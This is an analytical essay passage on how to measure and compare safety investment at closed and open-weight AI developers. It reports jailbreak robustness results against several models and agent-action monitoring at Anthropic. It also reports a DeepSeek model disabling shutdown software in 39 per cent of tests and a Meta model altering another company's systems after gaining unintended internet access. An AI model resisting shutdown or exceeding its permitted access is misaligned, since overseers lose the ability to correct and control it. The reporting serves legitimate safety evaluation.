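Account enforcement can also serve both commercial and safety aims. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports Anthropic's estimate that 5 to 7 per cent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service. These customers probably include other AI companies that train their own models on Claude's answers. Staff who find these companies protect Anthropic's business from imitators and may also prevent a competitor from copying Claude's abilities without its safeguards.

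### Computing power that headcounts miss

Headcounts leave out most of what a large developer spends. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly 10 billion dollars in the third quarter of 2026, or close to 40 billion a year. Divided among 5,300 employees, that is about 7.5 million dollars per person, roughly 19 times the 400,000 dollars a year assumed earlier for a safety specialist's pay and related costs.

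Much of that computing power serves customers, but researchers also need some of it. Two safety teams of 50 people, each costing 20 million dollars in salaries, would look identical in a headcount. If one had 5 million dollars of computing power and the other had 100 million, the second could run experiments that the first couldn't afford. OpenAI's leaders reportedly kept turning down requests for chips from the company's superalignment team. Granting those requests would not have changed the team's headcount.

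Counting only computing power tends to understate safety work because, as Infobae notes, safety research usually needs less of it than the large training runs that produce new models. A company could have 15 per cent of its researchers working on safety and use 6 per cent of its research compute for it, even if those researchers had all the computing power they needed.

Anthropic also reported in its post that safety received 12 per cent of the computing power for research carried out by AI agents, twice its share for all research and development. Both figures are from the same week, so Anthropic's critics and defenders could each quote the one that suited their case.

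The same percentage can also represent very different amounts of money. If Anthropic had spent 6 per cent of its estimated 4.1 billion dollars of research computing on safety in 2025, that would have been about 246 million dollars. That is more than MiniMax spent on all its research computing in nine months, and more than Z.ai spent in six. Either company could have spent half its research computing budget on safety in those months and still spent much less than Anthropic would have.

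AI agents now do some work that once required more staff. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a safety research project that Anthropic gave to nine Claude agents, which proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings. The agents closed 97 per cent of the performance gap they were working on, compared with 23 per cent for two human researchers in a week. The agents' work took 800 hours in total and about $18,000 of computing.

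Eight hundred hours is about 20 working weeks for one person, but the agents do not count towards Anthropic's headcount. The comparison somewhat favours the agents, since two people working a normal week would put in about 80 hours. The result also comes from a single project, which Anthropic chose and reported itself, and there is little reason to expect the same result on problems where progress is harder to measure.

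Agents also create safety work. According to Soni, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026, nearly six for each employee. Automated monitors screened every action before an agent carried it out. They made more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one action in 47,000, or at least 21,000 in total. A separate monitor reviews records afterwards and marks one or two in a thousand for further analysis.

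No human staff could check several hundred actions a second, so most of the cost of this monitoring has to be computing. An open-weight developer that used agents in its research could run the same kind of monitoring, and a count of its safety staff might not show whether it did.

### Contractors and outside testers

A developer can have people work on the safety of its models without employing them. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic invited METR to study how fast its AI development was speeding up. METR's researchers interviewed staff and examined confidential data, including test results for unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

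Anthropic's headcount of 5,300 excludes METR's researchers but includes the employees who gathered the data and answered their questions. Anthropic also plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company, with access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. If a competitor hired ten people to do the same job, it would have ten more safety staff than Anthropic for about the same amount of scrutiny, even though its evaluators would be less independent.

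Contract workers can make a bigger difference at a small firm. Suppose the open firm in the example pays an outside company for 12 testers over four months. Their work equals that of four full-time employees over a year, or half that of the firm's own safety team. Counting them in both the safety total and the research and development total would raise safety's share of research and development staff from 5 to 7.3 per cent, but an outsider relying on LinkedIn would still count only the eight safety employees.

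Outsourcing other work also changes the safety share. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) found 27 vacancies at xAI for producing or labelling training data. They found no dedicated jobs of this kind at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and noted that other developers tend to outsource the work or keep the hiring less visible. A company that employs 500 labellers directly has a larger workforce, and so a smaller safety share, than an otherwise identical company that buys the same labels from a contractor.

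A parent company can take on some of the work too. Google's sales organisation sells DeepMind's Gemini models, so DeepMind needs few salespeople of its own. Similarly, Alibaba's company-wide abuse staff might also handle complaints about its Qwen models. An analyst who counted only the Qwen team would leave them out, but counting all of Alibaba would mean dividing the safety total by a workforce that mostly does not work on AI.

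Open-weight developers can also get help from people they don't pay, since anyone with suitable hardware can test a published model and report its faults. Adding that testing to a developer's safety total would credit the company with other people's work. The testing can still improve later models if someone at the company reads the reports and acts on them.

### Counting safety papers

Companies disclose little about their staff, so some outsiders have looked at what they publish. Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications page. Finke used one of Google's Gemini models to estimate, from each title, how likely the item was to be about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke counted an item as safety if the estimated probability for safety was above about 50%,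 then fitted a trend over time for each company.

Anthropic's safety share clearly fell, OpenAI's rose, and DeepMind's seemed to rise slightly. Finke concluded that people who judged OpenAI and Anthropic only on recent output might rank them equally, despite Anthropic's stronger reputation for safety. But the companies' uncertainty ranges overlapped or nearly did, and Finke warned that the count might have little to do with how much safety research the companies do.

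The safety shares in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* depend partly on which pages Finke counted. A reader of the cross-posted version pointed out that Anthropic publishes much of its safety research on a separate alignment blog, which Finke had not included. Anthropic may also have started writing more about products such as Claude Code without doing any less safety research. DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific work that has little to do with language models, which lowers its safety share. Finke also gave a short blog post the same weight as a long paper, and suggested that a better study would use preprints and perhaps weight them by the number of authors.

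Another commenter made an objection that better data collection would not solve. The commenter argued that the share of work on leading language models that goes to safety matters most, and that companies publish very little of their work on these models. They rarely share research that would help competitors improve their models, but many are willing to publish safety research. Finke replied that successful results ought to appear eventually, perhaps after six months. The commenter answered that companies rarely publish research that improves the leading models, even after a delay.

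I think this objection is decisive when comparing closed and open-weight developers. Suppose a closed developer completes 100 research projects, 10 on safety and 90 on capabilities. It publishes 8 of the safety projects and 9 of the capabilities projects, so 47 per cent of its publications are about safety. An open-weight developer completes the same mix and also publishes 8 safety projects, but it publishes 60 capabilities projects to help people build on its models, so only 12 per cent of its publications are about safety. The developer that was more open about its methods looks much worse, even though both devoted 10 per cent of their projects to safety.

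Classifying papers by title can also miss safety work. DeepSeek put its comparison of R1 with and without risk control in a long safety report attached to its main paper on the model. A classifier given only the main paper's title would probably label the paper as capability research. Finke did not test this, because the count left out DeepSeek, Alibaba and other companies without a convenient list of publications. The count therefore provides no evidence for or against the common belief, which Finke mentions, that Chinese open-weight developers devote the fewest resources to safety.

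### Counting job advertisements

Job advertisements are harder to keep secret than research, because companies must publish them to attract applicants. Denain and Hutcheson sorted the open positions at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind in early March 2026 by type of work. Over the previous year, sales and related jobs had grown from 17 to 31 per cent of Anthropic's vacancies and from 18 to 28 per cent of OpenAI's. Research made up 12 per cent of vacancies at Anthropic and 7 per cent at OpenAI.

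Their article has no separate figure for safety jobs, but it shows why a share of all staff is a poor measure for companies growing this way. If Anthropic fills those vacancies, salespeople will make up a larger share of its workforce, and the safety share will fall unless safety hiring keeps pace.

The research figures describe people the companies want to hire, so research could make up 7 per cent of OpenAI's vacancies and a much larger share of its existing staff. If a company advertises 100 research jobs in each of two years while its total vacancies double from 500 to 1,000, research's share of vacancies halves even though the company wants no fewer researchers. Denain and Hutcheson also warn that one advertisement may lead to ten hires, one or none, and that 20 vacancies may be for a large team or for one that does not exist yet.

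The numbers can also be small. OpenAI had 21 vacancies related to designing its own chips, or 3 per cent of its total, which suggests about 700 vacancies overall and roughly 50 in research. If 10 of them were in safety, two unfilled jobs left over from the previous year would noticeably change the result.

Job advertisements are more useful for following one company over time. Epoch AI now archives vacancies at Anthropic and OpenAI daily, so someone could track whether either company is looking for more people to do alignment research, test models or investigate abuse. The job descriptions would also help to separate service-side jobs from work before release, which a total headcount cannot do. However, a company would advertise few safety jobs if it already had enough safety staff or had no interest in hiring any.

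The archive covers two closed developers, so it cannot be used to compare them with open-weight ones. AsiaOne reported that DeepSeek's June 2026 notice offered jobs in full-stack development, algorithms, core AI research, product management and deep learning. That list includes no safety jobs, but it may be incomplete, and an engineer hired to work on algorithms could spend much of her time training models to refuse dangerous requests.

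## Does a small safety staff show underinvestment?

Even after settling every question of definition, an analyst might find that an open-weight developer spends a smaller share of its budget on safety than a closed one. She could argue that the open-weight developer is neglecting safety, or that it has less safety work to pay for. Both arguments rest on premises that people rarely state.

### The two arguments

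The underinvestment argument runs as follows:

1. The open-weight developer spends a smaller share of its budget on safety than the closed developer.
2. For their size, the two developers need the same amount of safety work.
3. Spending on safety tracks the effort that goes into it.
4. Therefore the open-weight developer puts too little effort into safety.

The cost-structure argument explains the same gap differently:

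1. The staff whom the open-weight developer lacks would monitor users, close accounts, run classifiers and respond to incidents on a hosted service.
2. This work is useless on copies that other people run.
3. A developer has no reason to pay for useless work.
4. Therefore the gap reflects a difference in costs and is no sign of neglect.

Even if all its premises are true, the underinvestment argument shows only that the open-weight developer does less safety work than the closed one, relative to what each needs, not that it does too little. The open-weight developer may still do enough if the closed one does more than necessary. And if the closed developer does too little, an open-weight developer with the same share of safety staff would be underinvesting too.

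### Testing the underinvestment argument

For real companies, the claim about a smaller share is often a guess, because developers such as Z.ai and MiniMax don't publish their safety spending. Even with full staff lists, the closed firm's share in the earlier example ranged from 1.4 to 3.1 times the open firm's, depending on what the analyst counted.

The premise that all developers need the same amount of safety work is the weakest of the three. The amount depends on what a developer's model can do, how many people use it and whether the developer can correct mistakes after release. A developer that doesn't host its model needs no staff to review appeals, but it needs to do more work before release because it can't repair downloaded copies. Overall, it could need more or less safety work than a developer that hosts its model.

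The closed developer with 1,000 staff has 50 people on pre-release work and 70 on service-side work, which is 12 per cent of its staff. An open-weight developer of the same size might need 80 people on pre-release work to make up for losing control of the model after release. If it has 80, it has no shortfall, although its share is only 8 per cent. An analyst who assumed that both developers needed the same number of safety staff would wrongly find it 40 people short. If it has 50, it matches the closed developer on pre-release work but is 30 people short of what it needs. The same analyst would find a gap of 70 and attribute it to service-side work, which an open-weight developer cannot do, when the real shortfall is in pre-release work.

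Spending does not closely reflect safety effort either. Anthropic made its classifiers far cheaper, and testers found no loss of protection. An open-weight developer can also save money by using a classifier that another company has published. Changes in staff or spending are more reliable evidence within one company over time, since a developer that halves its safety team and changes nothing else is probably doing less safety work.

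### Testing the cost-structure argument

Some, but not necessarily all, of the missing staff would work on a service. In the earlier example of an open-weight developer with only 20 safety staff, 30 of the 100 missing people would have done work that every developer can do.

Nobody can monitor or ban the user of a private copy, but investigating abuse on a service can still benefit downloaded copies of the developer's next model. Investigators learn what attackers try, and the developer can use that knowledge when it trains that model.

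MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, rejects a broader version of the argument, that all safety work on open models is pointless because anyone can remove the safeguards. He points out that people can also strip safety features from closed models by fine-tuning them or by training another model on their answers, and nobody concludes that closed developers should leave those features out.

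The parallel is weaker than he suggests, because a company that offers fine-tuning can screen the training examples and close the customer's account. His conclusion still holds for a different reason. Most people use a model without modifying it. A bank that builds an assistant on an open model doesn't want to remove the model's refusals, and a model can also cause harm that nobody intended.

MacCarthy gives the example of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model. During a cybersecurity test, an outside tester's misconfiguration gave the model internet access, and it altered another company's internal systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2, but deciding to publish them does not make such a fault less likely.

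The last premise, that developers have no reason to pay for useless work, is plainly true. But the conclusion follows only if no other work would be useful instead. The salaries of 70 people could pay for better data filtering, more tests of altered versions, or a classifier for other hosts to install. Certain jobs do not exist at an open-weight developer because the work would be useless there, but the developer could still have left its remaining jobs unfilled.

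The developer also chose its cost structure. By publishing the weights, it gives up the ability to monitor other people's copies or ban their users, which is one of the drawbacks of that choice.

### One model, two firms

In a hypothetical case, two firms each own a copy of the same finished model, and each has spent $4 million on identical pre-release work. Firm A keeps the weights private, hosts the model, and spends another $6 million a year on service-side safeguards. Firm B publishes the weights, hosts nothing, and spends nothing more.

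Suppose 1,000 people a year try to use each firm's model for serious fraud or hacking, and the model's refusals stop 500 of them. A's classifiers, monitoring and bans stop 400 of the remaining 500, so 100 succeed. With B's model, all 500 succeed. If half of the people B's model refused then find a version with the refusals removed, B's total rises to 750.

B does save money by not employing service staff like A's, who would have no requests to check and no accounts to close. But at least 400 more people a year succeed in misusing B's model, and the harm to their victims doesn't appear in B's financial accounts.

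How much this matters depends on how much damage the average case would do. A spends 6 million dollars to stop 400 cases, or 15,000 dollars per case. If the average case would do 1,000 dollars of damage, that spending prevents 400,000 dollars of harm. If the average is 100,000 dollars, it prevents 40 million.

Even if the harm is that high, whether B underinvested depends on what more it could have done before release. If another $2 million of data filtering would have prevented half the misuse, B left useful work undone. If no extra work would have helped, B already had all the safety staff it could use, and its mistake was releasing the model at all.

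B's release of its model also reduces how much A's safety spending protects the public. People whom A bans can download B's model instead, while A still pays 6 million dollars a year to protect its service.

### When a release adds little risk

B's best defence uses the same reasoning. If a third firm had already published an equally capable model, the 400 people would have used that one, and B's release would have changed little. According to this marginal-risk argument, a developer should answer for the risk its release adds to what people could already do, rather than for all the harm its model makes possible.

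The argument depends on what is already available. In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) recommended that the government track, among other things, the difference in capabilities between open and closed models. Several organisations now estimate this difference, usually by finding the closed model that performs about as well as a new open one and comparing their release dates.

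Epoch AI collects its estimates for general ability and hacking in *Open-weight models*. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026) and then Z.ai's GLM-5.2 (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). Britain's AI Security Institute measured hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The Straits Times reported NIST's estimate for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, in *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

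| Estimate | Open-weight models | Ability | Months behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Average of leading models | General | About 3 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Average of leading models since January | General | 4 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
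| NIST, September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | About 4 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

The choice of tests accounts for some of the spread. V4 Pro looked about as capable as models released two months earlier on the tests DeepSeek selected for its own report, but was level with a model released eight months earlier on CAISI's tests, some of which are not public. AISI thinks its results slightly underestimate open models because it did not tune its setup to them. It had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months in hacking through most of 2025, so that gap has probably narrowed.

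AISI treats the gap as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. Marginal risk should instead be measured against the best model that an attacker can already use freely. A new open model adds little to the risk if it is weaker than existing open models. If it surpasses them all, it adds more, even when closed models are well ahead, because closed models come with safeguards that it lacks.

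Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026. In Anthropic's tests, it developed working attacks in 12 per cent of attempts, compared with 14 per cent for Anthropic's own Mythos, according to The Straits Times. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic had offered an early version of Mythos only to selected defenders. Most attackers therefore had nothing comparable before GLM-5.3, and Z.ai could not say that its release added little to what they could already do. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and may want the danger to look large, but NIST also ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models for hacking.

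Some closed models resist misuse better than others, which helps the marginal-risk argument somewhat. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research group FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading closed models reliably. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below about 14,000 dollars. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were far cheaper to break, and the costs differed more than a hundredfold. An attacker who can cheaply jailbreak a capable closed model gains less from an open release. Jailbreaking a closed model is still not equivalent to having open weights, because the developer can fix the weakness or ban the attacker.

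A developer may be justified in omitting some safeguards if its model adds little marginal risk. It still has to test the model, because it cannot know how much risk the model adds until somebody has measured the model's capabilities.

### Less capable models and smaller firms

An open-weight developer can also reply that its model is too weak to do much harm. This is convincing for a university laboratory whose model writes passable summaries. It is becoming less convincing for the leading open models, because the number of months they lag behind the best closed models is a poor measure of danger. If the best closed models cannot carry out a cyberattack, an open model six months behind them probably can't either. Once they can, anyone may be able to download that ability six months later, even though the lag hasn't changed.

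In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen since it began testing. AISI cautioned that open models might not repeat these jumps. By October, the security firm Irregular had found that GLM-5.3 could complete three of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of 10 in a similar but not identical assessment. GLM-5.3 was thus well behind the best closed model, but still capable enough to worry about. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for about $1,000 each.

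These results cover only hacking, and AISI warns against using its tests to draw conclusions about other abilities. A model could be dangerous in hacking but harmless in biology, or the reverse.

Small firms complain that the fixed minimum of safety work burdens them most. If so, safety should take up a larger share of their budgets. A team of 15 that costs 6 million dollars a year takes up 10 per cent of a 60-million-dollar budget but 0.1 per cent of a 6-billion-dollar one. A small firm with a low share has probably not reached the minimum, unless it splits the cost with others or uses safeguards they have published.

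The complaint can show that the firm cannot afford the work, but this is hard to believe of Z.ai. Its revenue in 2025 was 105 million dollars, according to CAISI, so a team costing 6 million would have taken almost 6 per cent of it. However, Z.ai was already spending far more than it earned. At the rate of its expenses in the first half of 2025, the team would have added about 1 per cent to its costs. By July 2026, investors valued the company at 65 billion dollars.

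The complaint is more convincing from a start-up without wealthy investors. Even then, the model poses the same risk to the public whether its developer is rich or poor, so someone else, such as a government institute, would have to do the testing.

### What the benefits of openness justify

Defenders of open release also argue that its benefits outweigh the risk. AISI notes that users can run the model privately, adapt it to their own tasks and keep using it even if the developer would prefer to withdraw it. Among the studies assessed in CSET's *The Use of Open Models in Research*, most of those that fine-tuned models or examined their inner workings needed the weights. Researchers who used closed models did almost nothing but prompt them. In an August 2026 letter on Microsoft's website, advocates also say they expect open-weight AI to strengthen competition and reduce risk.

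The claim about reducing risk is the most disputed. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic, calls this overstated because hospitals cannot change their tactics in a week, as ransomware gangs can. Both could be right about different defenders, since Hugging Face has engineers who can put a new model to work within days and few hospitals do.

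The benefits of openness can justify a release that leaves some risk, but they are a poor reason to skip affordable work that would have reduced it. Suppose that B's users gain 60 million dollars a year from having the weights instead of access to a hosted service, and that the extra misuse costs victims 40 million. Publishing the model does more good than harm. But if 2 million dollars of filtering would halve the 500 successful cases of misuse and so prevent 25 million dollars of harm, B should still have paid for it. Users would lose little from the filtering. A hospital, for example, could keep its patients' records just as private with a filtered model.

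### Evidence that could separate the explanations

A small safety staff can result from either neglect or a different cost structure. The difference should show in the safety work that an open-weight developer can still do. A developer that merely has lower costs should test altered versions of its models, protect any service it runs and do more as its models become more capable. A neglectful developer would probably do this work poorly too.

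Tests of altered models are especially informative, because an open-weight developer needs them more than a closed one and can run them without a hosted service. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposed four practices for evaluating open-weight models and reviewed 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. One family met all four practices, and most met none.

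Cost structure alone is unlikely to explain such a poor record, since all developers can evaluate their models before release. But the proposal appeared in May 2026, after the releases it covers, so the developers were not ignoring an agreed standard. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) found that safety practices differed widely between developers and that there was no commonly adopted standard for deciding when or how to release advanced models openly.

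A developer may also run tests without publishing the results. An outsider can infer less from silence when publication is rare. Suppose the outsider thinks a developer is equally likely to be diligent or neglectful, and suppose 70 per cent of diligent developers publish tests of altered models, compared with 10 per cent of neglectful ones. Publication would raise the chance that the developer is diligent to about 88 per cent, and silence would lower it to 25 per cent. If only 10 per cent of diligent developers and 1 per cent of neglectful ones publish, silence lowers the chance only to about 48 per cent. Few developers publish such tests at present, so publishing should raise an outsider's opinion of a developer more than silence should lower it.

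A developer's own service is a good place to look for neglect, because the developer controls the machines and can see the requests. The developer cannot excuse poor protection of that service by pointing to copies of its model that run on other people's computers.

The easiest way to judge whether a developer's safety effort rises with capability is to compare the developer with its own past. Z.ai reported no results of its own for GLM-5.2 on hacking ability, safeguards or resistance to hijacking, as CAISI noted. Two months later, it delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks for additional safety testing, according to The Straits Times. This suggests that Z.ai was taking a more capable model more seriously, although the length of the delay doesn't show how many people worked on the testing.

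The resulting safeguards were still weak. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past them in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests, and the same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. Irregular found that GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks it was given. Z.ai may have tested the model without changing much, or run out of time to fix what it found. It may also have decided that security professionals need a model that does not refuse such tasks.

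Weak safeguards are therefore only indirect evidence of how much a developer spent. A developer may get a poor result because it spent too little, chose a bad method or cared more about avoiding needless refusals. Google has far more money than most developers, but its Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the cheaper models to jailbreak in FAR.AI's tests.

### DeepSeek

FAR.AI also tested DeepSeek's V4-Pro. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, May 2026) reported that the model refused every direct request for help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or terrorism. Under three fairly simple attacks, however, its safeguards failed 98 to 100 per cent of the time in every field. Each attack took between 15 minutes and two and a half hours to prepare, and the model kept nearly all its ability afterwards. One was a publicly known jailbreak written for an earlier DeepSeek model,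 and it worked unchanged.

Struppek and colleagues present this as a danger of open release because nobody can repair a downloaded copy, but they ran all their attacks through DeepSeek's own API. DeepSeek controls that API and could have blocked a jailbreak that was already circulating on social media. The cost-structure argument does not explain this failure, which happened on machines where monitoring and filters do work.

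DeepSeek also knew how to build such a filter, since its risk control system had stopped most unsafe answers to jailbroken requests in the company's own tests of R1. The API may have run without a comparable filter in 2026, or the attacks may have got past it. DeepSeek may expect business customers to add their own safeguards, and its public chatbot could be better protected than the API. But a developer can apply weapons classifiers to its own service, as Anthropic does, rather than leave this to customers.

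The US government's evaluations also found weak safeguards, but they are harder to interpret. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025) reports that DeepSeek's most secure model at the time answered 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for US reference models. DeepSeek's agents were also 12 times more likely than leading US ones to obey malicious instructions that outsiders had planted in their work. NIST's announcement quotes the Commerce Secretary celebrating American dominance, so it is reasonable to be somewhat suspicious of its framing. However, FAR.AI, which has no role in promoting US industry, found similar weaknesses in a later DeepSeek model.

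CAISI's 2026 study of DeepSeek's V4 Pro covered only ability and cost. Its July assessment of GLM-5.2 did test safeguards and included V4 for comparison. CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own servers without added filters, while it tested the US models with the classifiers that ordinary customers face. This is a fair way to compare what the public can get, but a less fair way to compare how carefully the developers trained their models, because part of the difference comes from hosting. CAISI warns that tests through the Chinese companies' own services might give different results.

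The comparison among the Chinese models avoids this problem because CAISI ran them all in the same way. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking questions, even with a public jailbreak, and answered fewer sensitive biology questions than the other Chinese models. But it refused none of the ten practical attack-development tasks CAISI set it. Overall, it appeared more robust than the other Chinese open-weight models, including DeepSeek's. Z.ai and DeepSeek both publish their weights, so open release cannot explain Z.ai's better results.

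DeepSeek has since made more visible efforts. It paid for Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which was published in November. Concordia AI designed, ran and interpreted the tests. DeepSeek agreed to the fee in advance and could not revise or veto the findings. According to *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026), the assessment examined whether the model could escape human control and found improvements, but also safeguards that people could bypass. A company indifferent to safety would be unlikely to commission a public report on those terms.

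Another Beijing group, Fangcun AI, tested the newer V4.1 Flash without funding or special access from DeepSeek. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that the model did better than earlier V4 models in several of 34 evaluations. When warned that shutdown was imminent, it disabled the shutdown software in 39 per cent of tests, but in only 2 per cent when testers told it to allow the shutdown. The model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, so it may behave differently in normal use. Most of these results concern the model's behaviour as an agent, and they don't show whether DeepSeek has fixed the weaknesses that FAR.AI found.

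The evidence suggests that DeepSeek underinvested in protecting its own API in the spring of 2026, and later developments suggest that it has since increased its efforts. Neither finding shows how many people DeepSeek employs on safety. One engineer could probably have blocked a known jailbreak in a few days, so the failure may have had more to do with priorities than staff numbers.

### A well-documented open release

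For gpt-oss, by contrast, OpenAI conducted a worst-case study, which is the safety work that open release makes most necessary, and published the results. The study did not require a hosted service. OpenAI also protects its own service. It is harder to judge from a single release whether OpenAI's effort on open models rises with their capability.

The example is less useful as a standard for firms that only publish weights. OpenAI already had specialists, computing power and a data filter from its work on closed models, and its subscribers paid for much of this. A start-up that repeated the whole study could reuse the published methods but would have to build most of these resources from scratch.

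## Measures that could be compared across both kinds of developer

OpenAI's work on gpt-oss is fairly easy to judge because the company published so much about it. Outsiders could judge other developers similarly if they knew what each one spends on different kinds of safety work, how much it does before a release, which risks it tests for, and how hard its safeguards are to defeat. Some of these measures tend to favour one kind of developer, some are easy to manipulate, and some depend on data that hardly anyone outside the companies has.

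### Spending by function

A developer could report its staff, computing costs and outside contracts for each of seven kinds of work, instead of giving one safety total. Five apply to all developers: filtering data, safety training, capability tests, alignment research and security. The sixth, service-side work, applies only to developers that host a model. The seventh, open-release work, covers what a developer does because other people will hold the weights, such as testing altered versions, training the model to resist tampering, and preparing classifiers for other hosts.

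The table shows invented figures for one year at two imaginary developers, a closed one that publishes no weights and an open one that runs no service. Staff are counted in full-time equivalents and costs in millions of dollars.

| Work | Closed: staff | Closed: compute | Closed: contracts | Open: staff | Open: compute | Open: contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | 6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
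| Safety training | 14 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 8 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Capability tests | 16 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 7 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Alignment research | 20 | 10.0 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Security | 24 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 6 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Service-side work | 70 | 6.0 | 2.0 | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Open-release work | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | 9 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The open developer's zero for alignment contracts reflects a choice, since it could have paid a university group to do research, but it had no such choice about service-side work. If it entered zeros there too, a reader adding up the columns would count the closed developer's 70 service staff as a shortfall at the open one. The closed developer has 150 safety staff in total and the open developer has 42, a ratio of 3.6 to 1. In the five rows that both fill in, the closed developer has 80 and the open developer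 has 33, a ratio of 2.4 to 1.

"Not applicable" needs a strict rule, or companies will use it to hide work they neglected. A developer should be able to mark the service row "not applicable" only if it runs no service. DeepSeek and Alibaba both run services, so they would have to fill it in. A closed developer could mark the open-release row "not applicable" only if it had published no weights and had no plans to.

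Security is harder to classify. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, requires companies that sign it to protect a model's weights until they publish or delete them. It also exempts models less capable than one people can already download. But after a release, an open-weight developer still has to guard its next model and its own computers.

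Comparing the amounts spent on safety favours large companies, while comparing shares of spending depends on the total used. Each developer should therefore also publish its total staff and computing costs for research and development, so that readers can calculate the shares. Work that makes a model both safer and more useful could go in a separate line. A company could still exaggerate its safety spending by moving part of a product team into the safety training row. Detailed definitions would make this harder, and an auditor could check the figures against payroll and computing records.

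The main obstacle is that companies don't publish staff numbers or costs for their safety work. Anthropic's Transparency Hub lists nine kinds of internal and external risk assessment, from threat modelling to outside certification, but gives no staff numbers or costs for them. Compiling these figures in a table would take some work, though a company that pays salaries and rents chips already has most of the raw data.

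### Effort before each release

Annual spending rises and falls with the number of releases. Figures for each model avoid this problem and cover work that both kinds of developer can do. The simplest measure is the number of staff-weeks worked on each model. A team of 15 works 390 staff-weeks in half a year.

Staff-weeks are harder to count when a developer reuses earlier work. OpenAI avoided most of the effort of building a data filter for gpt-oss by adapting one from GPT-4o. Counting the original effort again would overstate the new work, but leaving the filter out would make OpenAI appear to have done less than it did. A developer could report only new staff-weeks and list the older tools it reused. Slower teams also log more staff-weeks for the same work, so the measure is better for spotting a developer that did almost nothing than for ranking two that both did a lot.

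Measuring safety compute as a share of training compute favours developers with small training runs, because the same tests amount to a larger percentage. The percentage should always appear with the absolute amount of safety compute. A developer could also inflate both figures by repeating an easy test thousands of times.

Casper and colleagues note that model cards often omit how much data a developer filtered and how much computing power the filtering took. This makes it harder to find out why one filter worked and another failed. Developers could publish both numbers with little effort, and attackers would learn little from them.

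The number of days given to outside testers is probably the most useful of these measures, because a company cannot produce it by relabelling its own staff. The European Commission's code gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate period for most risks and testing methods, not as a fixed minimum.

Testers can do much more with 20 days if they have good access. A tester with the weights, or with a version with its safeguards removed, can find out what the model can do, while one who can only send prompts through a filtered service learns how well the service resists attack. The code says testing teams should have suitable access to such versions and to the model's internal signals. Testing teams should also have relevant training data and past results, enough computing power, and engineers who can fix faults that make the model look weaker than it is. The Future of Life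 Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), part of the institute's AI Safety Index, sets out the same provisions as a reference point.

Developers should report both the number of testers and the number of days they worked. Two people working for 20 days and eight people working for five both provide 40 person-days, but the larger team could not finish a study that takes three weeks. Developers should also report which version of the model they gave the testers. Otherwise, a company could meet its target by supplying an early, weaker model and releasing a better one a month later.

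In a comparison of safety testing, only tests done before release should count for an open-weight model, because later findings cannot affect the decision to release it. A closed developer could report later testing separately.

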